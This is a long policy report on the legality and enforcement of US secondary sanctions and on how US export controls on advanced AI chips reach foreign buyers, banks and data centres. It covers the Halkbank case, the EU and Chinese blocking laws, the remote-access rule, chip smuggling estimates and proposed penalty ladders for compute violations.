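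A second test is whether governments at risk of sanctions are selling dollars faster than others. That would require reserve figures for each country, adjusted for exchange rates, but many of these governments, including China's, do not publish the breakdown by currency. Currency trading is easier to observe. If dealers began to exchange lira for won through the yuan instead of the dollar, the dollar's 89 percent share would start to fall. That would give Washington more reason to worry than another record year at CIPS.

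## Are secondary sanctions lawful, and how do other governments resist them?

International law generally lets a state decide which foreigners may use its banks and markets, but gives it much less freedom to punish foreigners for what they do abroad. Closing a foreign bank's American account is therefore easier to defend than prosecuting the bank. The European Union and China have both forbidden companies to obey certain American sanctions, but their largest banks have usually complied with American sanctions to protect their dollar business.

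### The legal dispute

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding, a state needs a substantial connection to whatever it regulates. The usual connections are its territory, the nationality of the people involved and a threat to its security. The United States also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has effects in its territory, such as foreign companies fixing the price of goods sold to Americans.

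The Turkish toolmaker that sells to Iran for lira has almost no such connection. The seller is foreign, the sale takes place abroad, and the effect on the American economy is negligible. Washington can argue that Iran threatens its security, but a few machines for a car factory have little to do with that threat, so an American law that simply forbade the sale would be hard to justify.

Defenders of secondary sanctions reply that there is no such law, because the United States only tells Americans not to deal with the toolmaker, which remains free to sell to Iran. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, largely accept this argument for what they call access restrictions. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, foreigners have no right to enter a country, bid for its contracts or use its banks, so a state that shuts them out only withdraws a privilege, even if it does so because of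 something they did abroad. States have refused port entry to ships that fished illegally on the high seas, and in 2017 several Arab states closed their ports to any ship travelling to or from Qatar. The Arab League's boycott of Israel also extends to foreign firms that trade with Israel. The United States passed laws to counteract that boycott but did not call it a breach of international law.

Opponents focus on the purpose of the threat, arguing that if a bank cannot survive without dollars, threatening to cut off its access to them works like an order, whatever the legal form. China's commerce ministry objected to the Graham Act, arguing that sanctions need United Nations authorisation and a basis in international law, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). Opponents can also appeal to the principle of non-intervention, which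 forbids a state to coerce another on matters that state may decide freely, such as its trade. But Ruys and Ryngaert find the principle too vague to settle the question, because it is unclear whether losing access to a foreign market counts as coercion.

Treaties may impose stricter limits. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between each other's goods, so an import ban or secondary tariff could breach that promise unless a security exception applied. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 2018 under a 1955 friendship treaty. In 2021 the court rejected the US objection that most of the disputed measures concerned Iran's trade with third countries, and allowed the case to proceed.

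The strength of these arguments depends on the penalty. The access argument is strongest for an order to close a foreign bank's account, because the order binds the American bank that holds the account and the foreign bank keeps its money.

A freeze also applies to property inside the United States, which gives Washington a firm territorial link. Ruys and Ryngaert therefore count a ban on using American property among the access restrictions. But the owner loses the use of something it already had, perhaps for years and without a trial. An investment treaty might give the owner a claim that a bank would not have if its account were merely closed.

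To fine or prosecute a foreigner, the government must also show that the foreigner had a duty to obey American law. Ruys and Ryngaert identify four links on which the United States has based this duty, and consider all of them too weak: an American parent company, American technology, the American financial system, and property that Cuba confiscated from Americans.

The dispute over parent companies goes back to at least 1965, when the United States ordered the manufacturer Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying vehicles for China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator to complete the sale, and Washington gave up.

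A bank in New York performs a service there when it clears a dollar payment, so the financial link is in one respect stronger than Ruys and Ryngaert allow. They object that the payer, the payee and the trade are all foreign. They therefore count penalties such as the one against BNP Paribas as secondary sanctions, although American law treats them as enforcement of primary sanctions.

### The prosecution of Halkbank

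Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, held accounts for Iran's central bank and national oil company. American rules limited how Iran could spend the oil money in those accounts. Prosecutors accused the bank of secretly moving $20 billion of this money by converting oil revenue into gold and cash and by inventing food shipments, according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026). The bank pleaded not guilty.

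The courts first considered the case of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him under IEEPA for conspiring to avoid secondary sanctions that the Treasury might impose in future. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Atilla* (2020) that this was wrong. The act punishes people who break or evade an existing prohibition, and no prohibition exists until the Treasury makes a finding against the bank, which it had never done for Halkbank.

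The court upheld Atilla's convictions on other grounds. He had conspired to send banking services, in the form of dollar transfers, from the United States to Iran. He had also conspired to obstruct the Treasury, whose officials he had repeatedly misled.

The ruling supports the view that secondary sanctions are conditions on access. A foreign banker does not commit a crime under IEEPA just by doing business that could bring secondary sanctions. Prosecutors must also show, for example, a payment through New York or a lie to American officials. But the ruling does not answer Ruys and Ryngaert's objection, because the court applied American law and treated the dollar transfers as a sufficient link to the United States.

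Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019. The bank argued that, as part of the Turkish state, it was immune from prosecution in another country's courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the American statute on foreign states' immunity did not protect the bank from criminal charges. In October 2025, the Court let stand a lower court's rejection of the bank's remaining immunity claim.

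Diplomacy then ended the case before trial. On 6 March 2026 Halkbank and the government signed an agreement to defer the prosecution. The bank had to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and hire an outside firm to review its compliance. It paid no fine and admitted no crime. Prosecutors told the judge that the agreement arose from efforts to arrange a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, in which Turkey had played an "instrumental role". The reviewer found no breaches, and the judge dismissed the charges on 17 June. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) notes that the dismissal was "with prejudice", meaning prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again.

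Halkbank paid nothing even though it lost its main legal argument, whereas BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion. Halkbank seems to have avoided paying more because Washington valued Turkey as a mediator than because of its legal defence.

### The European blocking law

The EU adopted its blocking law, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996 in response to the new American acts on Cuba and Iran. Britain already had a similar statute, which described such foreign measures as damaging to British trade without calling them unlawful. The EU went further and declared that the American laws violated international law.

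The regulation has four main effects on EU companies and residents:

- They may not comply with the American laws listed in its annex, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act.
- They must tell the European Commission within 30 days if those laws affect their interests.
- European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.
- They can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them.

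A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU.

In its first years, the regulation was part of a wider campaign in which the EU also brought a WTO complaint over the Helms-Burton Act, then suspended it during negotiations. Under a political settlement in 1998, the United States waived penalties on European companies. The campaign worked because the Clinton administration wanted to avoid a trade dispute, and the regulation was never seriously tested.

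In August 2018, just as President Trump's sanctions returned, the EU added the main American laws on Iran to the annex of its blocking statute. European companies left Iran anyway. Ruys and Ryngaert list Renault, Citroën, Scania and Siemens among those that abandoned projects or agreements there. The European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, declined to finance projects in Iran because it raised money on American markets. In November Swift, which is subject to EU law, cut off several Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

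EU member states set the penalties for breaking the blocking law, and Germany's maximum fine was €500,000. A large company could lose far more in the United States, and Pinsent Masons explains that most would not take that risk. European law still allowed companies to leave Iran for commercial reasons, which gave them a strong incentive to say that the business was no longer profitable.

Bank Melli, the Iranian state bank, challenged such a withdrawal. Its Hamburg branch bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland for about €2,000 a month. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Soon after OFAC relisted Bank Melli in November 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason.

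In December 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* that the blocking law applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying a listed American law, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it fails, a national court can declare the cancellation void.

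The court limited this rule by requiring the national judge to consider whether keeping the contract would impose a disproportionate loss on the company, and whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to withdraw. The judgment therefore makes a silent withdrawal harder to defend, but it also gives a company a better excuse when the American threat against it is more severe. The Commission does sometimes grant permission. In 2020 it allowed Clearstream, a German securities depository, to comply with American sanctions on an Iranian-owned investor, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2023.

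### INSTEX

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a company in Paris meant to remove the need for international payments in trade with Iran. It would match European exports to Iran with European imports from Iran.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital supplier in Tehran, and an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. Under the plan, the Italian company would pay the German one in euros. A partner organisation in Iran would arrange for the hospital supplier to pay the pistachio exporter in rials. Both sellers would get their money without any of it crossing Iran's border or passing through an American bank.

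The method avoids dollar clearing but not secondary sanctions, so European companies could still lose their American business. INSTEX therefore began with food and medicine, which the United States already exempted. It also needed roughly equal trade in both directions, but Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, so Iran's sales to Europe were too small to pay for the goods Iran wanted.

INSTEX completed its only transaction, a delivery of medical goods, in March 2020. Its shareholders, which by then included several more European governments, decided to close it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. The Swiss channel for humanitarian trade had written assurances from the US Treasury, whereas INSTEX offered companies only political support from European governments. That support could not restore a lost American account.

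### China's rules and the order of 2 May 2026

China's commerce ministry issued its Blocking Rules in January 2021, drawing partly on the EU regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) explains the procedure. A Chinese person or company has 30 days to report a foreign measure that restricts its normal trade with a third country. Government departments then jointly assess whether the measure improperly applies a foreign country's law outside its territory. If it does, the ministry can issue a prohibition order, and anyone who suffers a loss because another party obeyed the foreign measure can sue. Unlike the EU regulation, which applies to every law listed in its annex, the Chinese rules forbid nothing until the ministry issues an order.

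The ministry did not issue such an order for more than five years. On 2 May 2026 it ordered that the American sanctions on Hengli's Dalian refinery and four others "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed".

The ministry issued the order under Articles 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the 2021 rules. The text also cites several broader laws, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. It does not cite the regulation that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in April, though some accounts attribute the order to that regulation.

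The reference to the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law could affect who has to obey the order. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reads the order as binding people and companies in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. The lawyer Zhao Deming argues in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) that the order is also a countermeasure under the 2021 law, which forbids any organisation to help carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions. On his reading, a foreign company that refuses to trade with a refinery could face a lawsuit and lose access to Chinese imports, exports and public contracts. Asia Times (2026) points out that the ministry did not clarify whether the order applies in Hong Kong, where companies settle much of the oil trade between China and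 Iran.

The April regulation is broader than the 2021 rules. It covers any foreign claim of jurisdiction that China considers improper, including investigations unrelated to sanctions. The government can put people who promote or carry out such measures on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets and bar them from the country. On 15 May the justice ministry used the regulation for the first time, to block an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Debevoise sees China's use of the narrower 2021 rules for the refineries as a sign of restraint.

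### A bank with branches in both countries

Suppose a large Chinese bank has its head office in Shanghai and a branch in New York. Hengli asks the bank to send $10 million to an oil supplier in the Gulf and to lend yuan to the Dalian refinery.

The dollar payment is the simpler request. The New York branch is a US person, so it has to freeze the money, as any other American bank would. The payment cannot go through, so the Shanghai office can tell Hengli to find another payment method. Zhao thinks a company does not normally breach the order by ending a transaction that the American listing has made impossible.

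The yuan loan would never leave China, and no American law forbids it. But if the bank makes the loan, the Treasury could close the bank's US accounts or freeze its American assets, including those of the New York branch. If the bank refuses because of the listing, it breaks the Chinese order and could face a warning, a fine or a lawsuit from Hengli.

The earlier formula for a bank's decision can show how much difference the order makes. Let C be the expected cost of Chinese fines and damages. The bank should now refuse only if:

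p × L > G + C

Suppose the bank, like the large bank in the earlier example, has $200 million a year at stake in the United States (L) and $2 million to gain from Hengli (G). Without the order, it should refuse if the chance of an American penalty (p) is above 1 percent. If the order adds an expected $3 million in Chinese fines and damages for refusing, the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. A bank that puts the chance at 5 percent still refuses, because its expected loss in the United States is $10 million. Expected Chinese fines and damages would have to reach $8 million to change that decision.

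The bank can also try to avoid the choice. It can ask the ministry for an exemption, which the ministry should decide on within 30 days under the rules, or ask OFAC for a licence, as Squire Patton Boggs suggests. It can let a small bank with no American business make the loan. Or it can refuse on credit grounds. The listing has made Hengli a riskier borrower, so a Chinese court might struggle to tell whether the bank was being ordinarily cautious or complying with US sanctions.

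A foreign bank's Chinese subsidiary has fewer options, because it has to follow the order regardless of its parent's global policy, and the parent may itself be a US person that cannot take part in the business.

### What Chinese banks and courts have done

Shortly before the order, China's financial regulator quietly told the country's largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refineries until further guidance, but not to call in existing loans, according to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed officials or bankers, but the instruction fits the past behaviour of China's big state banks, which have followed American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even senior Hong Kong officials. Beijing appears to want smaller companies to defy Washington while its main banks keep their dollar accounts.

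Hengli did not rely on Chinese protection either. It denied ever trading with Iran and said it would seek to have the sanctions removed. Its parent group also cut the sanctioned refinery's stake in a Singapore trading company from 100 percent to 5 percent, well below the level at which an OFAC freeze extends to a subsidiary.

Chinese courts may put more pressure on foreign banks than the ministry has. In July 2023 HY Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through JPMorgan Chase and Citibank, but the payments never arrived. OFAC listed the trader seven months later as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told HY Energy that the money was frozen or had gone to OFAC. In February and March 2026 HY Energy sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's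 Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) reports that both courts accepted the cases. The suits do not depend on the May order, and HY Energy is not under sanctions. If HY Energy wins, an American bank could have to pay twice, once to OFAC and once to its customer.

No fine or exemption under the May order appears to have become public. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026), a survey of Chinese enforcement from June to August, lists no second prohibition order, although China imposed many other countermeasures in those months. When the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba in November, China's commerce ministry condemned the decision and reserved the right to respond (Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026)). Trump said after his May visit to China that he was considering lifting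 the sanctions on the five refineries, so the order may have been more useful to Beijing as a bargaining tool than as a rule for banks.

### European and Chinese versions of the same tool

The EU has long condemned American secondary sanctions, but since June 2024 its rules have allowed it to bar EU companies from dealing with foreign banks that help Russia's war effort. In July 2025 it barred them from dealing with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border. The EU maintains that its sanctions are not extraterritorial because they bind only people and companies under its jurisdiction. An American order to close a correspondent account also binds only those under American jurisdiction, so it is hard to accept the EU's argument without applying it to such orders too.

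In August 2025, China retaliated against EU measures on Chinese banks by targeting two Lithuanian banks. It did so without United Nations authorisation, which it says sanctions need. The EU revoked its measures on 23 April 2026. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* presents the revocation as a success for retaliation, but the EU could also have acted because the Chinese banks had changed their business.

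China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 reached much further. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. Under the rules, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a product if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. A Korean company selling a $1,000 motor to a Dutch customer would need Beijing's permission if the motor contained $1 worth of those rare earths. The rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, and officials would review licence applications for advanced chips case by case.

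China planned to start enforcing most of these rules in December 2025, but in November it suspended that part for a year under its trade truce with the United States. The rules depended on a physical ingredient, unlike the American threat to banks. China could refuse to sell more rare earths to a company that broke them, and defend this as a restriction on access. A fine on the Korean company would be harder to justify, because China's claim would depend on where $1 of material came from in a product made and sold abroad.

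China has kept using the method on a smaller scale. Since early 2026, its export-control announcements have increasingly forbidden anyone in any country to transfer Chinese goods with military uses to foreign companies it has listed.

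## How are limits on AI computing enforced abroad today?

The United States limits foreign access to AI chips mainly through export controls. Like China's rare-earth rules, these controls apply to the product wherever it goes, so a Malaysian company that resells restricted chips to China can break US law without dealing with any American. Banks in every country also risk penalties if they finance a sale they know is illegal. But unlike the sanctions on Iran and Russia, none of the main chip controls on China puts a foreign bank's US accounts at risk. Smugglers have probably taken tens of thousands of chips to China despite the controls, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

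### Limits on chips and limits on training runs

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can limit it by keeping those chips from particular buyers, as American export controls do, or by capping the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. No international agreement caps training runs, although researchers have proposed treaties that would. The nearest existing rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which allows developers to train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) but gives them extra duties if they do.

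An export control limits how fast a company can compute, while a training cap would limit how much computing goes into one model. Suppose a developer has 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, of which training might use 40 percent. The developer would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, or six months with twice as many chips. Export controls that kept it at 760 chips would delay the training run but not prevent it. A cap below 10²⁵ operations would forbid the run however long it took, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been doing, which shipping records don't show.

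### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces it in Taiwan. Another Taiwanese company builds it into a server and ships the server to a data centre in Malaysia. The chip has never been in the United States, but US export rules still cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, claims authority over goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods with more than a minimal amount of controlled American content. It also claims authority over certain goods that foreigners make with controlled American software, technology or tools. This last claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, which works in stages:

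1. The bureau considers how the manufacturer made the chip. The rule can apply if the manufacturer used specified American technology or software, or if its factory relies on equipment derived from them. Almost all advanced chip factories use American equipment.
2. It considers the chip itself. The version of the rule for AI covers chips above certain performance levels and the servers that contain them.
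3. It considers the destination and the buyer. For most electronics, the rule applies only to shipments to places such as Russia and Iran, or to particular listed companies. For advanced AI chips it applies worldwide, and the bureau kept that scope in a new rule of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
4. If the chip meets all these tests, it comes under US export rules. The seller may still not need a licence, because that depends on the country, the buyer and the intended use.
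5. The rules stay with the chip after delivery. If the Malaysian data centre later sells it to a Chinese company, the data centre needs a licence for that sale.

The chip provides the link to the United States, much as a New York bank does when a foreigner pays in dollars. Because of that link, a reseller that ignores the rule breaks US law and can be fined or prosecuted, which makes the rule closer to a primary sanction than to a secondary one. Ruys and Ryngaert consider American technology too weak a link, but the United States also has practical leverage. A chip factory that defied the rule could lose the American equipment, spare parts and software it needs.

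### The Entity List

The bureau's Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that may receive specified goods only if the seller has a licence. For some of them, the bureau also applies a broader version of the foreign direct product rule, so more goods made abroad need a licence.

Putting a company on the Entity List does not freeze its assets. The Bureau of Industry and Security told banks in 2024 that a listed company could still receive financial services, although they should weigh the listing heavily when judging the customer's risk. A Chinese chip designer on the Entity List can therefore keep a dollar account, which it would lose if OFAC put it on the SDN List.

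A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, the same test OFAC uses for its freezes. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). As of December 2026, a company is therefore not subject to Entity List restrictions merely because a listed company owns 60 percent of it.

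This gap matters less for advanced AI chips, because another rule requires a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, whether or not either company is listed.

### What China may buy

On 13 January 2026 the bureau began to decide case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The new policy did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

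A licence comes with conditions, some of which continue after the sale:

- The seller must certify that its exports will not materially delay American orders.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The companies involved must identify the chips' users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

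Sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the US government collect an import duty. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, Trump used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 to impose a 25 percent tariff on these chips the day after the licensing change.

Some researchers estimated that Chinese companies could buy just under 1 million H200s under the policy, according to Tang and Tran. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. But the chips licensed for sale may not all be sold, because Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry and has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also took a minimum share of Chinese chips.

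The American policy seems likely to continue. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

The licence conditions are hard to enforce inside China. A buyer can move the chips after they arrive or use a shell company to hide who is running them. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips and cannot switch them off. Early tools such as this are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. Hanoi is about 200 miles from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a reading near the border might not show whether a chip was in Vietnam or China. Tang and Tran report that experts still see value in a rough location because it would help a small agency decide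 which chips to investigate.

### Chinese companies outside China

Chinese companies also buy chips for data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for these sales as part of a worldwide system. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not make clear whether sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence.

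The Commerce Department settled the question on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that they did. It also let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep running them until further notice. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, took this permission as a sign that American companies had been making such sales. It pointed to a surge in orders from South-East Asia over the previous year. Many other companies were building data centres there, so the surge does not show how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries. FDD also complained that the guidance did not require chip makers to check who their customers were.

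A Chinese company can also use chips without buying any, by renting time on them over the internet. In January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to regulate a foreigner's remote use of controlled chips if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This could include chips in American data centres, where a rental involves no export. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

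The administration meanwhile used its existing powers over exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it receives the chips needs a licence too. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

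The bureau measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million, so a Chinese company could rent about 760 H100s from a data centre before the operator needed a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing future supplies of chips.

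A Chinese developer might respond by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators. The bureau counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to work as one, but ten separate centres would each stay under the threshold. The developer could use them for ten smaller jobs. If it connected them for a single large training run, the bureau could argue that they had become one system, but it would first have to detect the connection. Tang and Tran explain that regulators worried about a job split ten ways might need a threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers, including universities and start-ups.

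The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. If a country tolerates evasion, the bureau may restrict imports from it, further limit its access to chips or put the companies involved on the Entity List.

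These consequences work through trade, and none involves a bank account. The absence of banking penalties is notable because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What banks have to do

US export rules apply to banks through a provision called General Prohibition 10. It forbids anyone in any country to finance or service goods covered by the rules while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It applies even if the payment is not in dollars, because US jurisdiction comes from the goods. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable.

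Suppose a Singaporean bank lends a Malaysian company $30 million to buy AI servers. The company says the servers are for its own data centre, and the bank has no reason to doubt this, so the bank has done nothing wrong. Then a Shenzhen company that is not named in the paperwork repays the loan, and the Malaysian company refuses to say who is using the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2024 guidance advises a bank that cannot resolve such doubts to refuse further business with the parties. Another loan could count as financing a known violation.

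The bureau accepts that banks usually know less than exporters about the goods, so it does not generally expect them to check every payment before sending it. It recommends checks beforehand only on payments likely to involve exports, and only against certain names, such as foreign military-intelligence agencies and people it has barred from receiving US exports. For other risks, banks should examine new customers and review transactions afterwards.

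FinCEN also expects banks to report suspected evasion. It asks them to include a set phrase so that investigators can find reports about export controls. After receiving a report, the Bureau of Industry and Security may send the bank evidence of a violation. The bank then has the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires, and the bureau expects it to stop financing the trade, if necessary by dropping the customer.

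This system can cut a known smuggler off from a cooperative bank, but it gives Washington less power than secondary sanctions would. To penalise a bank, the bureau needs evidence that the goods were covered by US export rules, that there was a violation and that the bank knew about it. The Treasury needs none of this evidence to close a foreign bank's US accounts under the Russia order, which already covers banks that help Russia's military-industrial base to obtain chips. The controls on China include no equivalent penalty, so a foreign bank that unknowingly handles payments for smuggled chips does not risk its US accounts under them.

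### Sanctions for stolen technology

Congress has authorised financial penalties for one type of technology offence. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must impose at least five of the twelve penalties the act lists. The list resembles the one in the Iran Sanctions Act and includes bans on banking transactions.

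The administration first used the act on 24 February 2026, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The main target was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys ways to exploit software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A former manager at an American defence contractor had sold the broker tools meant only for the United States and its allies, and an American court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. The State Department also sanctioned the broker's owner and a company in the UAE, and OFAC used a separate order on cybercrime to freeze the US assets of people and companies in the network.

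The case did not involve AI chips, and the act would not cover most chip smuggling, because someone who buys genuine Nvidia servers and ships them to China has not stolen a trade secret. The act could, however, apply to a company that knowingly used a stolen chip design or stolen AI model code.

### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to guess how much smuggling had gone unseen.

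In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. If a chip costs $30,000, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is close to the middle estimate for 2024, but black-market prices vary widely and the three months may not be typical.

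Both estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both are also much smaller than the number of chips Washington has been willing to license. The January policy might allow Chinese companies to buy nearly 1 million H200s, about seven times the middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

Prosecutors have brought several cases against alleged smugglers. Morrison Foerster describes three from 2025:

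| Case | Alleged method | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (August) | A Californian company shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments |
| Janford Realtor (November) | A Florida front company used fake contracts with buyers in Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper (December) | A network relabelled chips in American warehouses | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports |

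In the Gatekeeper case, workers replaced the manufacturer's labels with an invented brand's and described the goods as "adapters". One defendant, who had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, pleaded guilty. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024 alone.

In all three cases, money came from China although the paperwork named buyers elsewhere. A bank that compared the payer with the named buyer could have noticed the mismatch. But banks often see only the payment, not the shipping documents, and a more careful smuggler would have sent the money through a company in the country named as the destination.

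In July 2025 an American supplier agreed to pay a $95 million civil penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for exporting chip-design software to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List, the largest recent corporate penalty that Morrison Foerster reports. In January 2026 a European company settled for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chip-making equipment to a listed factory. In that case, the United States applied its controls to a sale between two companies inside China.

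A much larger affair remains unresolved. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes reports that an executive of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, helped arrange $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A tenth of that total would be more than seven times the value of the chips in the Gatekeeper case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after a scandal involving the same executive. His departure heightened fears about Chinese companies renting chips in South-East Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The bureau announced its new rule the following week.

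The bureau has few people to enforce these controls abroad. Its officers can visit a named buyer to check whether the goods arrived, and ALX failed such a check in Singapore. But Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for the 2026 fiscal year, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. Under the November rule, officials must also review licences for four South-East Asian countries and find out who is renting the chips in those countries' data centres.

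## What would a ladder of financial penalties for compute violations look like?

A ladder of penalties for AI computing violations could start with the companies that sell or run undeclared chips, and extend to their banks and insurers only after a public warning. The US government already has most of the powers it would need. Researchers who have proposed international limits on AI often call for sanctions, but have mostly not specified which foreign companies would face them, on what evidence, or for how long.

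### What researchers have proposed

The clearest sequence of economic penalties comes from a plan for "middle powers", countries too weak to compete with the United States and China in AI. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the plan to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed published red lines, all members would together impose stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

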